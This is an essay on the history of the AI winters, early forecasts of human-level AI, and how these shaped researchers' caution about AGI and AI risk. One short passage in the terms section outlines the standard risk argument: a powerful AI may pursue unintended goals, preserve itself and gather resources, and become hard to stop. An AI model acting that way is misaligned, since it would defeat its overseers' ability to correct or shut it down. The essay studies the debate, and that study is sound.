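# How the AI winters shaped researchers' skepticism toward AGI and AI risk

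## The claim and the history behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that do things that people need intelligence to do, became a research field under that name in 1956. By the usual account, its researchers have twice since then promised more than they delivered and lost funding and reputation as a result. Many people in the field cite these slumps, known as "AI winters", to explain why most AI researchers for decades avoided discussing machines as capable as humans, and why many dismissed warnings that such machines could be dangerous.

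The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, gives this explanation briefly in a report on the future of AI research. According to AAAI (2025), over-promising brought on several winters, other computer scientists often viewed the field with skepticism, and AI researchers "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future". Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom speculated instead. When people began to argue that machines more capable than humans might escape human control, their argument "clashed with the academic AI community's general aversion to futuristic speculation". Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired the chapter containing this passage. The report carries some institutional weight, since 24 experienced researchers worked on it and 475 answered an accompanying survey (AIhub,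 *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

Conitzer had told a longer version nine years earlier in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In that account, early successes led to extravagant promises, but methods that worked on toy examples then failed on real problems, and the field's funding and reputation fell. Researchers who wanted scientific respect moved to narrow technical questions and learned to avoid anything they saw as hype, including talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. The short and long versions share an author, so they should not count as independent evidence. Both are also insiders' accounts of their own profession, which is a reason to check them against other evidence.

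Other senior researchers draw a different lesson from the winters than Conitzer and Russell, whose chapter uses them to explain a silence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired another chapter of the AAAI report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which cites the winters as a reason for restraint. It attributes them to the collapse of hype and describes the excitement about generative AI as another round of hype. About a third of the survey's respondents answered that chapter's questions, and 79% of those who did disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality.

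### What the terms mean

An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after results disappoint high expectations. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists the symptoms: research money dries up, companies shut down pilot projects, and applicants replace "AI" in their proposals with labels such as "decision support". In 1984, near the peak of a boom, AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, as a warning to each other. Most accounts place one winter in the mid-1970s and another in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

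*Human-level AI* means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Surveys of researchers often use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI with broad, human-like competence, unlike a system built for one task such as chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, arrived at it independently in 2002 and popularized it with Ben Goertzel, according to a profile of Legg in TIME. Some definitions are stricter than others. In TIME's wording, AGI is a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a person can do, but such a machine might still cost more than a human worker and so fall short of HLMI. Two researchers can therefore give different dates for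 "human-level" machines because they define the term differently.

*AI risk* here means the possibility that very capable AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The AAAI chapter outlines the usual argument. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so a powerful system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which would make it hard to stop. Unfair algorithms, fraud and unsafe cars are also real harms of AI, but the claim about the winters does not concern them.

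### Two winters

The founders of AI expected major advances soon, and some said publicly that machines would rival the human mind within a generation. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council report, describes how researchers' bold visions became exaggerated as they reached the public. The founders also depended on very few funders. From the 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided most of the American funding.

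Machine translation lost funding first. In 1966 a US advisory committee, ALPAC, reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or would be able to soon, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing AI for Britain's Science Research Council, concluded that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended support for AI at all but two universities. Also in 1973, the US Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, and the leading American labs lost the lenient funding terms they had worked under.

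Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders and reported large savings. Japan announced a national project to build intelligent computers, DARPA responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative, and the expert systems industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. But the systems were brittle and expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its own, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and investors stopped backing AI startups. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to Haigh's later column *Between the Booms*.

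Historians dispute how severe each winter was. *A brief history of AI* (2021) gives the conventional account, in which British and American funding cuts slowed the field until the 1980s. Haigh denies that this winter happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, another Communications of the ACM column, Haigh shows that membership of the ACM's main AI interest group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. Haigh accepts that the later collapse was real, though even then universities seem to have kept their AI courses.

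### Four links in the claim

The claim joins four statements, and each can fail separately:

1. Researchers overpromised, and the field paid for it.
2. The field drew a lesson from the experience and enforced it.
3. The lesson made work on AGI disreputable.
4. The same lesson led researchers to dismiss warnings about AI risk.

To show that researchers overpromised and suffered for it, we need dated forecasts by leading figures and evidence that funders held the failures against them. Lighthill's complaint about unmet promises, quoted in *NLP Meets the World* (2025), is evidence of this kind. Congress's restriction on ARPA is not, because legislators were worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, and the restriction affected many fields besides AI. The 1980s pose a harder problem for the claim. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016),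 which draws on several histories of the field and many original predictions, concludes that the decade's hype was much more about commercially useful, narrow expert systems than about human-level AI. If so, the deeper of the two winters was a reaction to a failed promise that had little to do with AGI, and the claim's proponents must explain why that failure discouraged talk of AGI.

Few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of it published between 1971 and 1992. This timing suggests that the disappointments of the 1960s and early 1970s caused the silence, and that the later collapse at most reinforced it. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the collection is weak evidence, since the people who assembled it came from one small social circle and may have missed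 forecasts made elsewhere.

A *norm against speculation* would be a professional expectation that serious AI researchers do not discuss when human-level AI will come or what it would do. Showing that one existed requires signs of enforcement, such as older researchers warning younger ones, referees and hiring committees marking people down, or colleagues ridiculing those who speculate. Lowered expectations are not enough, because researchers who tried to build general intelligence and found it very hard had good reason to lower them even without professional pressure. AAAI notes that before the 2010s many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", but this evidence is more ambiguous. Shame over past promises would explain it, and so would the separate origins of much of the work. Haigh writes that IBM's speech recognition group, which used statistics from the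 1970s on, did not regard its work as AI. Open discussion without penalty would count against a norm, and some took place. In 2008 the president of AAAI commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, whose remit included the prospect of "human-level" abilities.

It is hard to tell whether AGI research was disreputable or merely rare. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe those who pursued general AI directly as a small minority, but a topic can be rare because nobody knows how to make progress on it. Conitzer says researchers moved to narrower problems "not only because of perception issues but also for technical reasons". Testimony about how colleagues behaved is better evidence of disrepute. Legg recalled on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that ten or twelve years earlier AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field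 would roll their eyes and walk away. Legg is not a neutral witness, since he has been proved right about the topic's standing, and records of rejected papers or failed job applications would be stronger evidence. Brooks's view counts against a sweeping version of the claim, because he thinks human-level intelligence was the goal that drew most researchers into AI during its first sixty years. Yet he also complained during the lean years that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". His remarks can both be true if researchers kept the ambition but stopped talking about it.

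The claim that this disrepute led researchers to dismiss warnings about AI needs the most support, because it does not follow from the other steps in the argument. A rule against promising what one cannot deliver protects a field from disappointed funders, but a warning promises them nothing. Researchers would have applied the rule to warnings only if they heard them as another inflated claim about what machines would soon do. Evidence for this would include skeptics comparing the warnings to the old hype, or researchers who worked through a winter dismissing the risk more often than comparable colleagues who arrived later.

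Evidence that skeptics had other grounds would undermine the claim, and several such grounds are on record. Conitzer mentions that AI researchers saw many components still missing and were used to reasoning over short periods. Some critics who study present-day harms distrust talk of extinction because they suspect companies of using it to look important and divert attention. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that imagined catastrophes crowd out urgent problems and help concentrate control. Someone could hold that view without knowing about Lighthill or expert systems.

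The links in the chain also depend on each other less than they seem to. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, the field as a whole grew while a few elite labs lost funding. But graduates of those labs gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, and a profession can enforce a lesson even if it misremembers the history behind it.

### Doubt about arrival and doubt about danger

"Skepticism" in this debate covers two opinions. One is that AGI is not near, or will not come from current methods. The other is that AGI would not be dangerous if it came. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) similarly separates the visible dispute over whether AGI threatens or benefits humanity from the underlying question of whether the world is heading toward a transformative AGI at all.

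People hold every combination of views on how near AGI is and how dangerous it is. Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In 2023, Legg also gave a 70% chance that by 2028 researchers would have solved the problem of making such systems behave as intended, and thus saw AGI as close and its danger as probably manageable. In 2016, Conitzer thought nobody could predict AI's progress to the end of the century, but still wrote that those who know most about AI "cannot be complacent".

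Surveys show the same separation. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce AGI, The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Someone who doubts that method can still fear AGI a great deal. In another survey, of 2,778 researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

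The failed forecasts that preceded the AI winters are some reason to distrust new forecasts of AGI, but they are not evidence about how a human-level machine would behave once built. In practice, doubt about AGI's arrival affects how researchers prioritize its risks. A researcher who expects AGI in a hundred years may agree that it could be dangerous and still see no point in working on the problem now. To people who expect AGI in ten years, this looks like dismissing the risk.

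## What early researchers promised, and how it was remembered

Accounts of overpromising in AI rely on a few quotations. Most come from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, and the most extreme comes from a magazine article that Minsky disowned. Some of the quotations are as bold in context as they sound alone, but later accounts have exaggerated others.

### Simon's forecasts of 1957 and 1960

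On November 14, 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was joint work with Allen Newell, his partner on some of the first AI programs, and a journal published it as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Operations researchers use mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Simon told them that their methods suited only well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, and that most executive decisions are not like that. He said computers could now begin to handle the other problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but are not guaranteed to.

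The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon had little evidence. He could point to a program that learned to tell two letters apart, one that found proofs of theorems, a decent checkers player and a few others, and he warned his audience that successful examples were scarce. He nevertheless predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He added, without a date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

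That last remark is a forecast of something like human-level AI, but it has no deadline, so nobody can score it. The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The delay mattered beyond chess because many early researchers thought the game was a route to intelligence in general. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall those researchers' faith that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human thought.

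Simon made his other famous forecast in a 1960 essay on whether machines would be managing corporations by 1985, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list the work that people would keep. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. A manager who types faster than any secretary still gains by leaving the typing to the secretary. Simon thought people would hold their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve moving flexibly through rough surroundings, in some face-to-face services, and in some non-routine problem solving. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois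 judges that these predictions held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research.

Comparative advantage softens Simon's forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests, because the principle still applies when machines can do everything. Simon thought machines would be "technologically" capable of any work, but that "economically" people would still have jobs. His famous sentence accurately conveys only the first of these views. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes blunter lines from the same year. Simon declared that in "much less than 25 years" there would be the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations", and that machines would match the brain's problem-solving powers within a decade. He was predicting something close to AGI by 1980, but not HLMI, which also requires machines to be cheaper than people.

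### Minsky and the Life magazine quotation

Minsky's undisputed forecasts are vaguer than Simon's. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this hard to refute, and "our lifetime" allowed more than half a century, since Minsky, then 33, lived until 2016. He was more definite in 1967, when he said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. By any ordinary measure of a generation, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

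The boldest quotation appeared in a November 1970 Life magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Darrach reported that other researchers thought fifteen years was more realistic.

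Minsky vehemently denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser notes that the article also contains errors anyone can check, such as misspelling the robot's name and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that Shakey could work on the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky had allowed a generation in print three years earlier, so a forecast of three to eight years would have been a startling change. The quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Minsky believed. It may still have shaped what Life's readers expected of AI, and researchers had to deal with those expectations whether or not they had created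 them.

Minsky's own account is also open to doubt. He later said that he had shared the "realism" of John McCarthy, founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. McCarthy first gave a similar estimate in print in 1977, when he told a reporter that success would take "five to 500 years" and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. His earlier expectations may have been different. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy's wide range is therefore good evidence of what the founders had learned by the late 1970s, but not of what they thought in the 1960s.

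### Researchers who expected less

Other prominent people were more careful from the start. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people to keep setting goals and judging results while computers did the routine work in between. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He soon became the first director of the ARPA office that paid for much of American AI. He had publicly allowed for centuries of delay before he funded the field, which makes it harder to argue that the agency was fooled by a promise about 1970 or 1980.

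Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI got its start. In 1961 he told a panel that existing computers worked very little like brains, and that recognizing patterns or translating languages might require a different kind of machine. In 1963 he nevertheless expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. But he said the problem of what people would do if machines became smarter than they are and began to take over was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. He based this on the low intelligence of existing machines and the difficulty of programming anything general. Shannon was setting aside the prospect of a machine takeover a decade before the first supposed winter.

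The optimists did not persuade everyone either. At the same 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, lectured on the limits of early AI programs. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky said an IBM 704 with more memory could still possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.) He also bet that the machine could read print faster than people. Pierce was unmoved and asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

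Individual remarks cannot show what the ordinary researcher thought, and for most of this period nothing does. The first survey dates from 1972, when Donald Michie of Edinburgh asked British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser gives these results for 67 respondents:

| Expected arrival of human-level intelligence | Share of respondents |
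|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The median respondent expected human-level machines between 1992 and 2022, and nearly three-quarters expected a longer wait than Simon had allowed in 1960. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, which counts 63 respondents, concludes that the field did not simply predict "twenty years" every year after Dartmouth. The survey did not measure how confident people were, and it is weak evidence about views in 1960, when researchers may well have been more hopeful. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine would set off explosive scientific progress by 1978. By 1970, he had moved his date for a superhuman machine to about 1994.

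Most of Michie's respondents had reached cautious views before Lighthill's report and the congressional restriction on ARPA, both of which came in 1973, so neither event can explain those views. The respondents had seen the government cancel machine translation in 1966, but they had also spent years watching programs fail. Lighthill's report on the field's excesses also had a narrower purpose than its reputation suggests. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Science Research Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, and Michie lost his funding as a result.

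### How far the retellings exaggerate

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions. The Life quotation is his clearest example. He also observes that the vast majority of early AI publications don't forecast human-level AI. The record may therefore overrepresent optimists, since researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

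Haigh is harsher, writing that early practitioners "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" what their methods could do to reproduce general human thought. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Muehlhauser describes how widespread and extreme the forecasts were, while Haigh describes the field's leaders. Those leaders had disproportionate influence. Minsky, Simon, Newell and McCarthy founded the three leading American laboratories, and by 1975 all four had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Haigh argues that because they had no product to sell, they depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. He also notes that researchers in graphics, databases and other parts of computing made overly optimistic predictions in the same years, which the technology eventually met and surpassed. AI's founders were unusual in how far the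 field fell short of their central promise over the following decades.

People have also changed details when retelling the story. A recollection on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page places the chess prediction in Simon's 1956 inaugural address as president of the operations research society, but he made it in a banquet talk a year later. The writer remembers laughing at it, "because I knew too much about chess". Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* dates a Simon prediction about 1985 to the late 1960s, but this appears to be the prediction from his 1960 essay. Its student author says Simon and Newell were for a while "a bit of an embarrassment" to the field. These errors are small, but moving a forecast from 1960 to the end of the decade makes Simon look more obstinate, because by then the early programs had disappointed many people.

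### What the 1980s boom promised

The promises made during the second boom were narrower. Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who became the chief promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the judgment of a skilled professional. That was a large claim, but it concerned one specialty at a time, such as diagnosing blood infections or working out the structure of a chemical compound. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that promoters often presented the phrase "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence".

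Press coverage from the time mostly fits this. In 1982 a Fortune magazine writer opened an article by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, then spent most of it on how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. Two years later the same writer reported that Minsky and another senior researcher, Roger Schank, thought the new systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The collection Muehlhauser used contains three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power toward an estimate of the brain's capacity, and their reasoning drew little on expert systems.

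There were exceptions. Japan's national project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. In the United States, Doug Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge until a program had enough to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. An industrial consortium funded Cyc, which aimed at broad intelligence but did not achieve what Lenat had hoped. Cyc is therefore better evidence than the companies are for the argument that the 1980s also tested general AI. But it outlasted the boom and moved to a private company in 1994, so its disappointing results are very unlikely to have set off the crash.

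AI researchers' own fears are the best guide to what was at stake. At the 1984 panel that introduced the phrase "AI winter", Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case: the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would quit, every startup would go under, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to keep any funding. He did not list a failure to build a machine as intelligent as a person. When the slump came, the companies failed for commercial reasons, mainly because their customers had trouble maintaining the software. In the same years, startups selling relational databases, which also came from university research, thrived.

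### How two disappointments became one lesson

Simon and Minsky made their forecasts of human-level AI between 1957 and 1967. As those forecasts failed in the 1970s, a few elite laboratories suffered, but the field as a whole kept growing. The deepest slump, which hurt nearly everyone, came in the late 1980s and followed promises about products, though in the familiar story it was punishment for the claims of the 1960s.

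Part of the explanation is that the same people lived through both. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that researchers were "being whipsawed by our history". He said that when money was hard to get, they had become locked into exaggerating more and more, and he feared that a new fad would end in the same disappointment. At the 1984 panel, senior scientists also reminded the field of its earlier over-optimistic predictions. The crash a few years later seemed to confirm their warning, which they had drawn from the failure of human-level AI, even though most of the new promises were much smaller.

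Senator finds that commercial potential drives AI's booms but that the busts also cut research funding. Because research and commercial software shared the label "AI," a scientist working on vision or reasoning could lose a grant when a company's order-processing software disappointed its customers. Researchers were partly responsible for this risk. In a study of the Lighthill report cited by Haigh, the historian Jon Agar finds that they had blurred categories in ways that let them turn narrow achievements into vast promises. This also left them vulnerable when a critic attacked the connection between a particular technique and general intelligence. A researcher who had presented a checkers program as a step toward a mind could not easily argue that a failed expert system was only office software.

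Later writers gave the two episodes a common name. Haigh suspects that online summaries, more than scholarly history, spread the idea of a winter in the 1970s. According to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, an AI-generated digest of an interview with him, the 1984 panel did not mention a previous winter, and it was only in the 1990s that MIT insiders applied the idea to the late 1970s. The digest is a weak source for such a specific claim, but it agrees with his published work. He has since expanded that work into a book, *The Brand That Wouldn't Die*, which ZKM's profile *Thomas Haigh* lists as forthcoming from MIT Press. On his *AI History Project* page, he says the book's central puzzle is how an ordinary academic discipline, with its courses and journals, coexisted with talk of a revolution that "always lay a decade away".

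Researchers could still have had good reason to stop forecasting human-level AI, because those forecasts did fail. Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, wrote that the field turned from general problem solvers to expert programs during the 1970s partly because building general intelligence was "very hard", and he remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as a boom. In those years researchers also learned from the new mathematics of computational complexity that many of their central problems, including planning and game playing, belong to classes with no known method that stays fast as the problems grow. Researchers could have learned all this without a funding collapse. The profession's own retelling gives little weight to these lessons. The AAAI chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* cites Haigh's column on the 1980s crash, yet fits the whole history since 1956 to a standard curve of inflated expectations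 and disillusionment that a consulting firm applies to technologies from blockchain to quantum computers.

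## How caution became a professional norm

AI researchers criticized their own exaggerations well before the crash of the late 1980s. At first they asked each other to describe existing programs accurately. By the 2010s, according to several researchers, the profession expected its members to avoid speculating about human-level AI at all. That rule is much stricter, since someone can speculate about the distant future without misdescribing any program. There is little evidence of how the first rule turned into the second.

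### Self-criticism in 1976 and 1984

By 1976, at least one insider thought that AI researchers presented themselves differently in public and in private. Drew McDermott (1976) attacked his colleagues' habits in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, eight years before he described an AI winter to them. He placed the field "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Researchers met the charge of crackpottery with dignity and appeals to science, he wrote, but in private they were proud of exploring weird ideas. He thought the pride was justified, because he saw no other way to make progress.

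McDermott spends most of the essay ridiculing three mistakes, which Paine (2009) summarized in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* for readers of the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. He called one of them "wishful mnemonics". A programmer names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, which leads readers, and often the programmer, to assume that the program understands something. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remedy, which was to name the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it did part of the work of understanding. He also mocked the belief that a program's parts would cooperate if they could communicate in English. Lastly, he ridiculed researchers who find the faults in version I of a program and then act as though version II already exists, which discourages others from doing the work.

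McDermott's standard applied to claims about programs that people had built or said they had built. People could still hope for intelligent machines or guess when they might come. He wanted to keep AI credible. He blamed a hacker culture for weakening the field's self-discipline, and he counted himself among the offenders.

By 1984 the field had plenty of money, and McDermott was more worried. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel he moderated at the 1984 AAAI conference. He attributed the phrase "AI winter" to "some". He thought the collapse he described was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He said the unease was strongest among people who had been in AI for more than about four years, and so had joined before the boom.

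Other senior figures felt the same way. Patrick Winston had complained two years earlier that the field was being "whipsawed by our history". John McCarthy, then AAAI's president, used his message in *AI Magazine* (vol. 5, no. 3, 1984) to call for better standards in AI research. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, writes that when funding returned in the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. His account is the best evidence that one generation passed the lesson to the next.

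The panelists disagreed about the lesson. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State wanted researchers to list what they knew how to do and to stop pushing weak theories too far. He recalled being frightened five years earlier by AI people who talked about cloning the human mind. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built DEC's expert system, doubted that the field would lose its funding because of disappointment. He expected customers with inflated hopes to become better informed and carry on.

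Roger Schank recalled that in about 1974 his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him, "you're promising too much", and that he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. Ten years later he had not done it, and he thought that fifty might not be enough. The warning had little force, since Schank ignored it and still ran a laboratory at Yale. Even after missing his own deadline, he complained that the field's expectations were too low, because researchers had forgotten that they were supposed to be making machines intelligent and were building products instead.

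The panel also discussed fear. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, had spent several days answering the public's questions about AI, and described "exaggerated fears" as the counterpart of exaggerated expectations. People worried about losing their jobs, their privacy and control over their lives. Waldrop did not mention machines that might escape human control. He said the public's fears were not groundless and urged researchers to take a position on them, as physicists had on arms control. The other speakers mostly talked about funding, products and training.

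### Grants, papers and jobs

A laboratory could gain by exaggerating, but the whole field would suffer if funders lost patience. Researchers were therefore unlikely to remain disciplined unless they had something to lose by exaggerating.

The best contemporary evidence suggests that grants worked partly against caution, although they seem the obvious means of enforcing it. McCarthy's *Comments on "The State of Technology in Artificial Intelligence"* (1977), a draft response to a survey of the field, compares researchers to a man in a Western whom the villains force to dance by shooting at his feet. Each one-paragraph accomplishment in the survey was another leap, made because sponsors wanted a list of the year's breakthroughs. "Now three breakthroughs per year per project is the norm", McCarthy wrote. He thought an honest general essay would read much like the previous year's, and a report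 on a single topic could end a whole program if it bored a congressional staffer.

These funders were rewarding frequent claims of success four years after Lighthill's report and the American restriction on military research. Winston described the same pressure when he complained about exaggeration in lean years. A shortage of funds did not by itself make researchers more modest, but it did favor projects with quick results. McCarthy wrote that a project had to demonstrate something analogous to a useful application, and that sponsors would not support work aimed only at discovering facts, "except as a sideline". He thought that about 5% of the field's work was theoretical and that the share should be about 20%. Anyone with a slow, general approach to intelligence would have struggled under these terms, however modestly they described it. McCarthy was writing in irritation, though, and added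 that he might revise his account of the funders if someone convinced him it was unfair.

Even in one well-known case of failure, it is unclear whether DARPA cut funding because the research had failed. At the 1984 panel, an audience member recalled that DARPA had funded research on understanding continuous speech from 1970 to 1975, then cut it severely after people judged it a failure. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, who had not been there at the time, had heard a different explanation. He thought officials had cut the speech program in favor of newer projects, and he said most of the agency's AI program had survived.

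The evidence on peer review is weaker still. Schank told the panel he had heard that the conference was accepting only completed scientific work. He called this "a horrible concept" because it would shut out new and half-formed ideas, but he admitted he did not know whether it had happened. Such a policy would have hurt speculative papers along with many others. A paper or proposal that failed because it discussed human-level AI would be much stronger evidence of a norm against speculation, but neither Schank nor McCarthy described one.

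The only direct recollection about hiring comes from Mitchell. When she finished her PhD in 1990, during the slump, someone advised her not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in her job applications. The advice suggests that people with some knowledge of academic hiring expected the label to hurt a candidate, but it does not show that a hiring committee ever rejected someone for using it. It also concerned only the name of the field, so a candidate could have followed it and still discussed the future of intelligent machines.

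Applicants in other fields had changed labels too. In 1984, a mathematician in the audience reminded the panel that universities had produced too many mathematics PhDs in the late 1960s and that many could not find jobs in their subject. He suggested that if AI went the same way, its researchers could call themselves computer scientists and, if that failed, mathematicians. People may change their label because jobs are scarce, even if they aren't ashamed of what their field promised.

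### Narrower problems and other names

Researchers' move to narrow problems is easier to document than any penalty for ignoring such problems. They had several reasons for the move, some of which came from the boom. Schank said in 1984 that it was easier to join a startup or a large company than to build a university laboratory and do science. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Commercial opportunity was already drawing people away from general questions before the crash.

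Nils Nilsson, who had helped to build the field, provides the best evidence that respectability was a motive for caution. In his history of AI, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) complained about colleagues who worried too much about their standing. They recalled that people used to criticize AI for its "flossiness", and told him that now the field had made solid progress, "let us not risk losing our respectability". These quotations follow the wording reproduced in the programmer Ciro Santilli's online notes on AGI research. Nilsson thought one result of this conservatism was a shift from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanize human-level intelligence, to "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought.

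Nilsson reported researchers' own reason for doing narrow work, which the general drift toward such work cannot reveal. He did not identify the researchers, though, and because he wanted the field to pursue strong AI, he may have noticed timid colleagues more than those who simply found narrow problems more promising. According to Santilli's notes, Minsky, McCarthy and Winston had similar complaints. Two of these men had founded leading laboratories, and Minsky had made some of the best-known forecasts that failed. If they were complaining that the field had become too cautious, the norm cannot have come only from chastened founders imposing it on their juniors.

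More sources describe researchers avoiding the label "AI" than any other form of caution. Conitzer and AAAI both report that machine learning researchers, who write programs that learn from data, avoided it, and Mitchell remembers them as quick to distinguish their work from AI, which was then discredited. AAAI adds that they preferred to stress the statistical rigor of their work. This was partly an accurate description, since much of the work came from statistics.

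Some people were also dropping the label "AI" before the winter that supposedly discredited it. At the 1984 panel, a man from a Fortune 50 company mentioned its four-person AI group, and Schank said he would be more comfortable if the company called them smart programmers working on hard problems. The man replied that they were already moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether, which he called "expectation management".

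Some researchers objected to the name "artificial intelligence" from the start, before the field had failed at anything. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, collects passages from two histories on how McCarthy chose it. When McCarthy and Claude Shannon edited a book together, Shannon insisted on the title *Automata Studies* because other titles seemed too flashy. The book attracted mostly narrow mathematical papers, which disappointed McCarthy, so he put "artificial intelligence" in the title of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Many attendees disliked the phrase.

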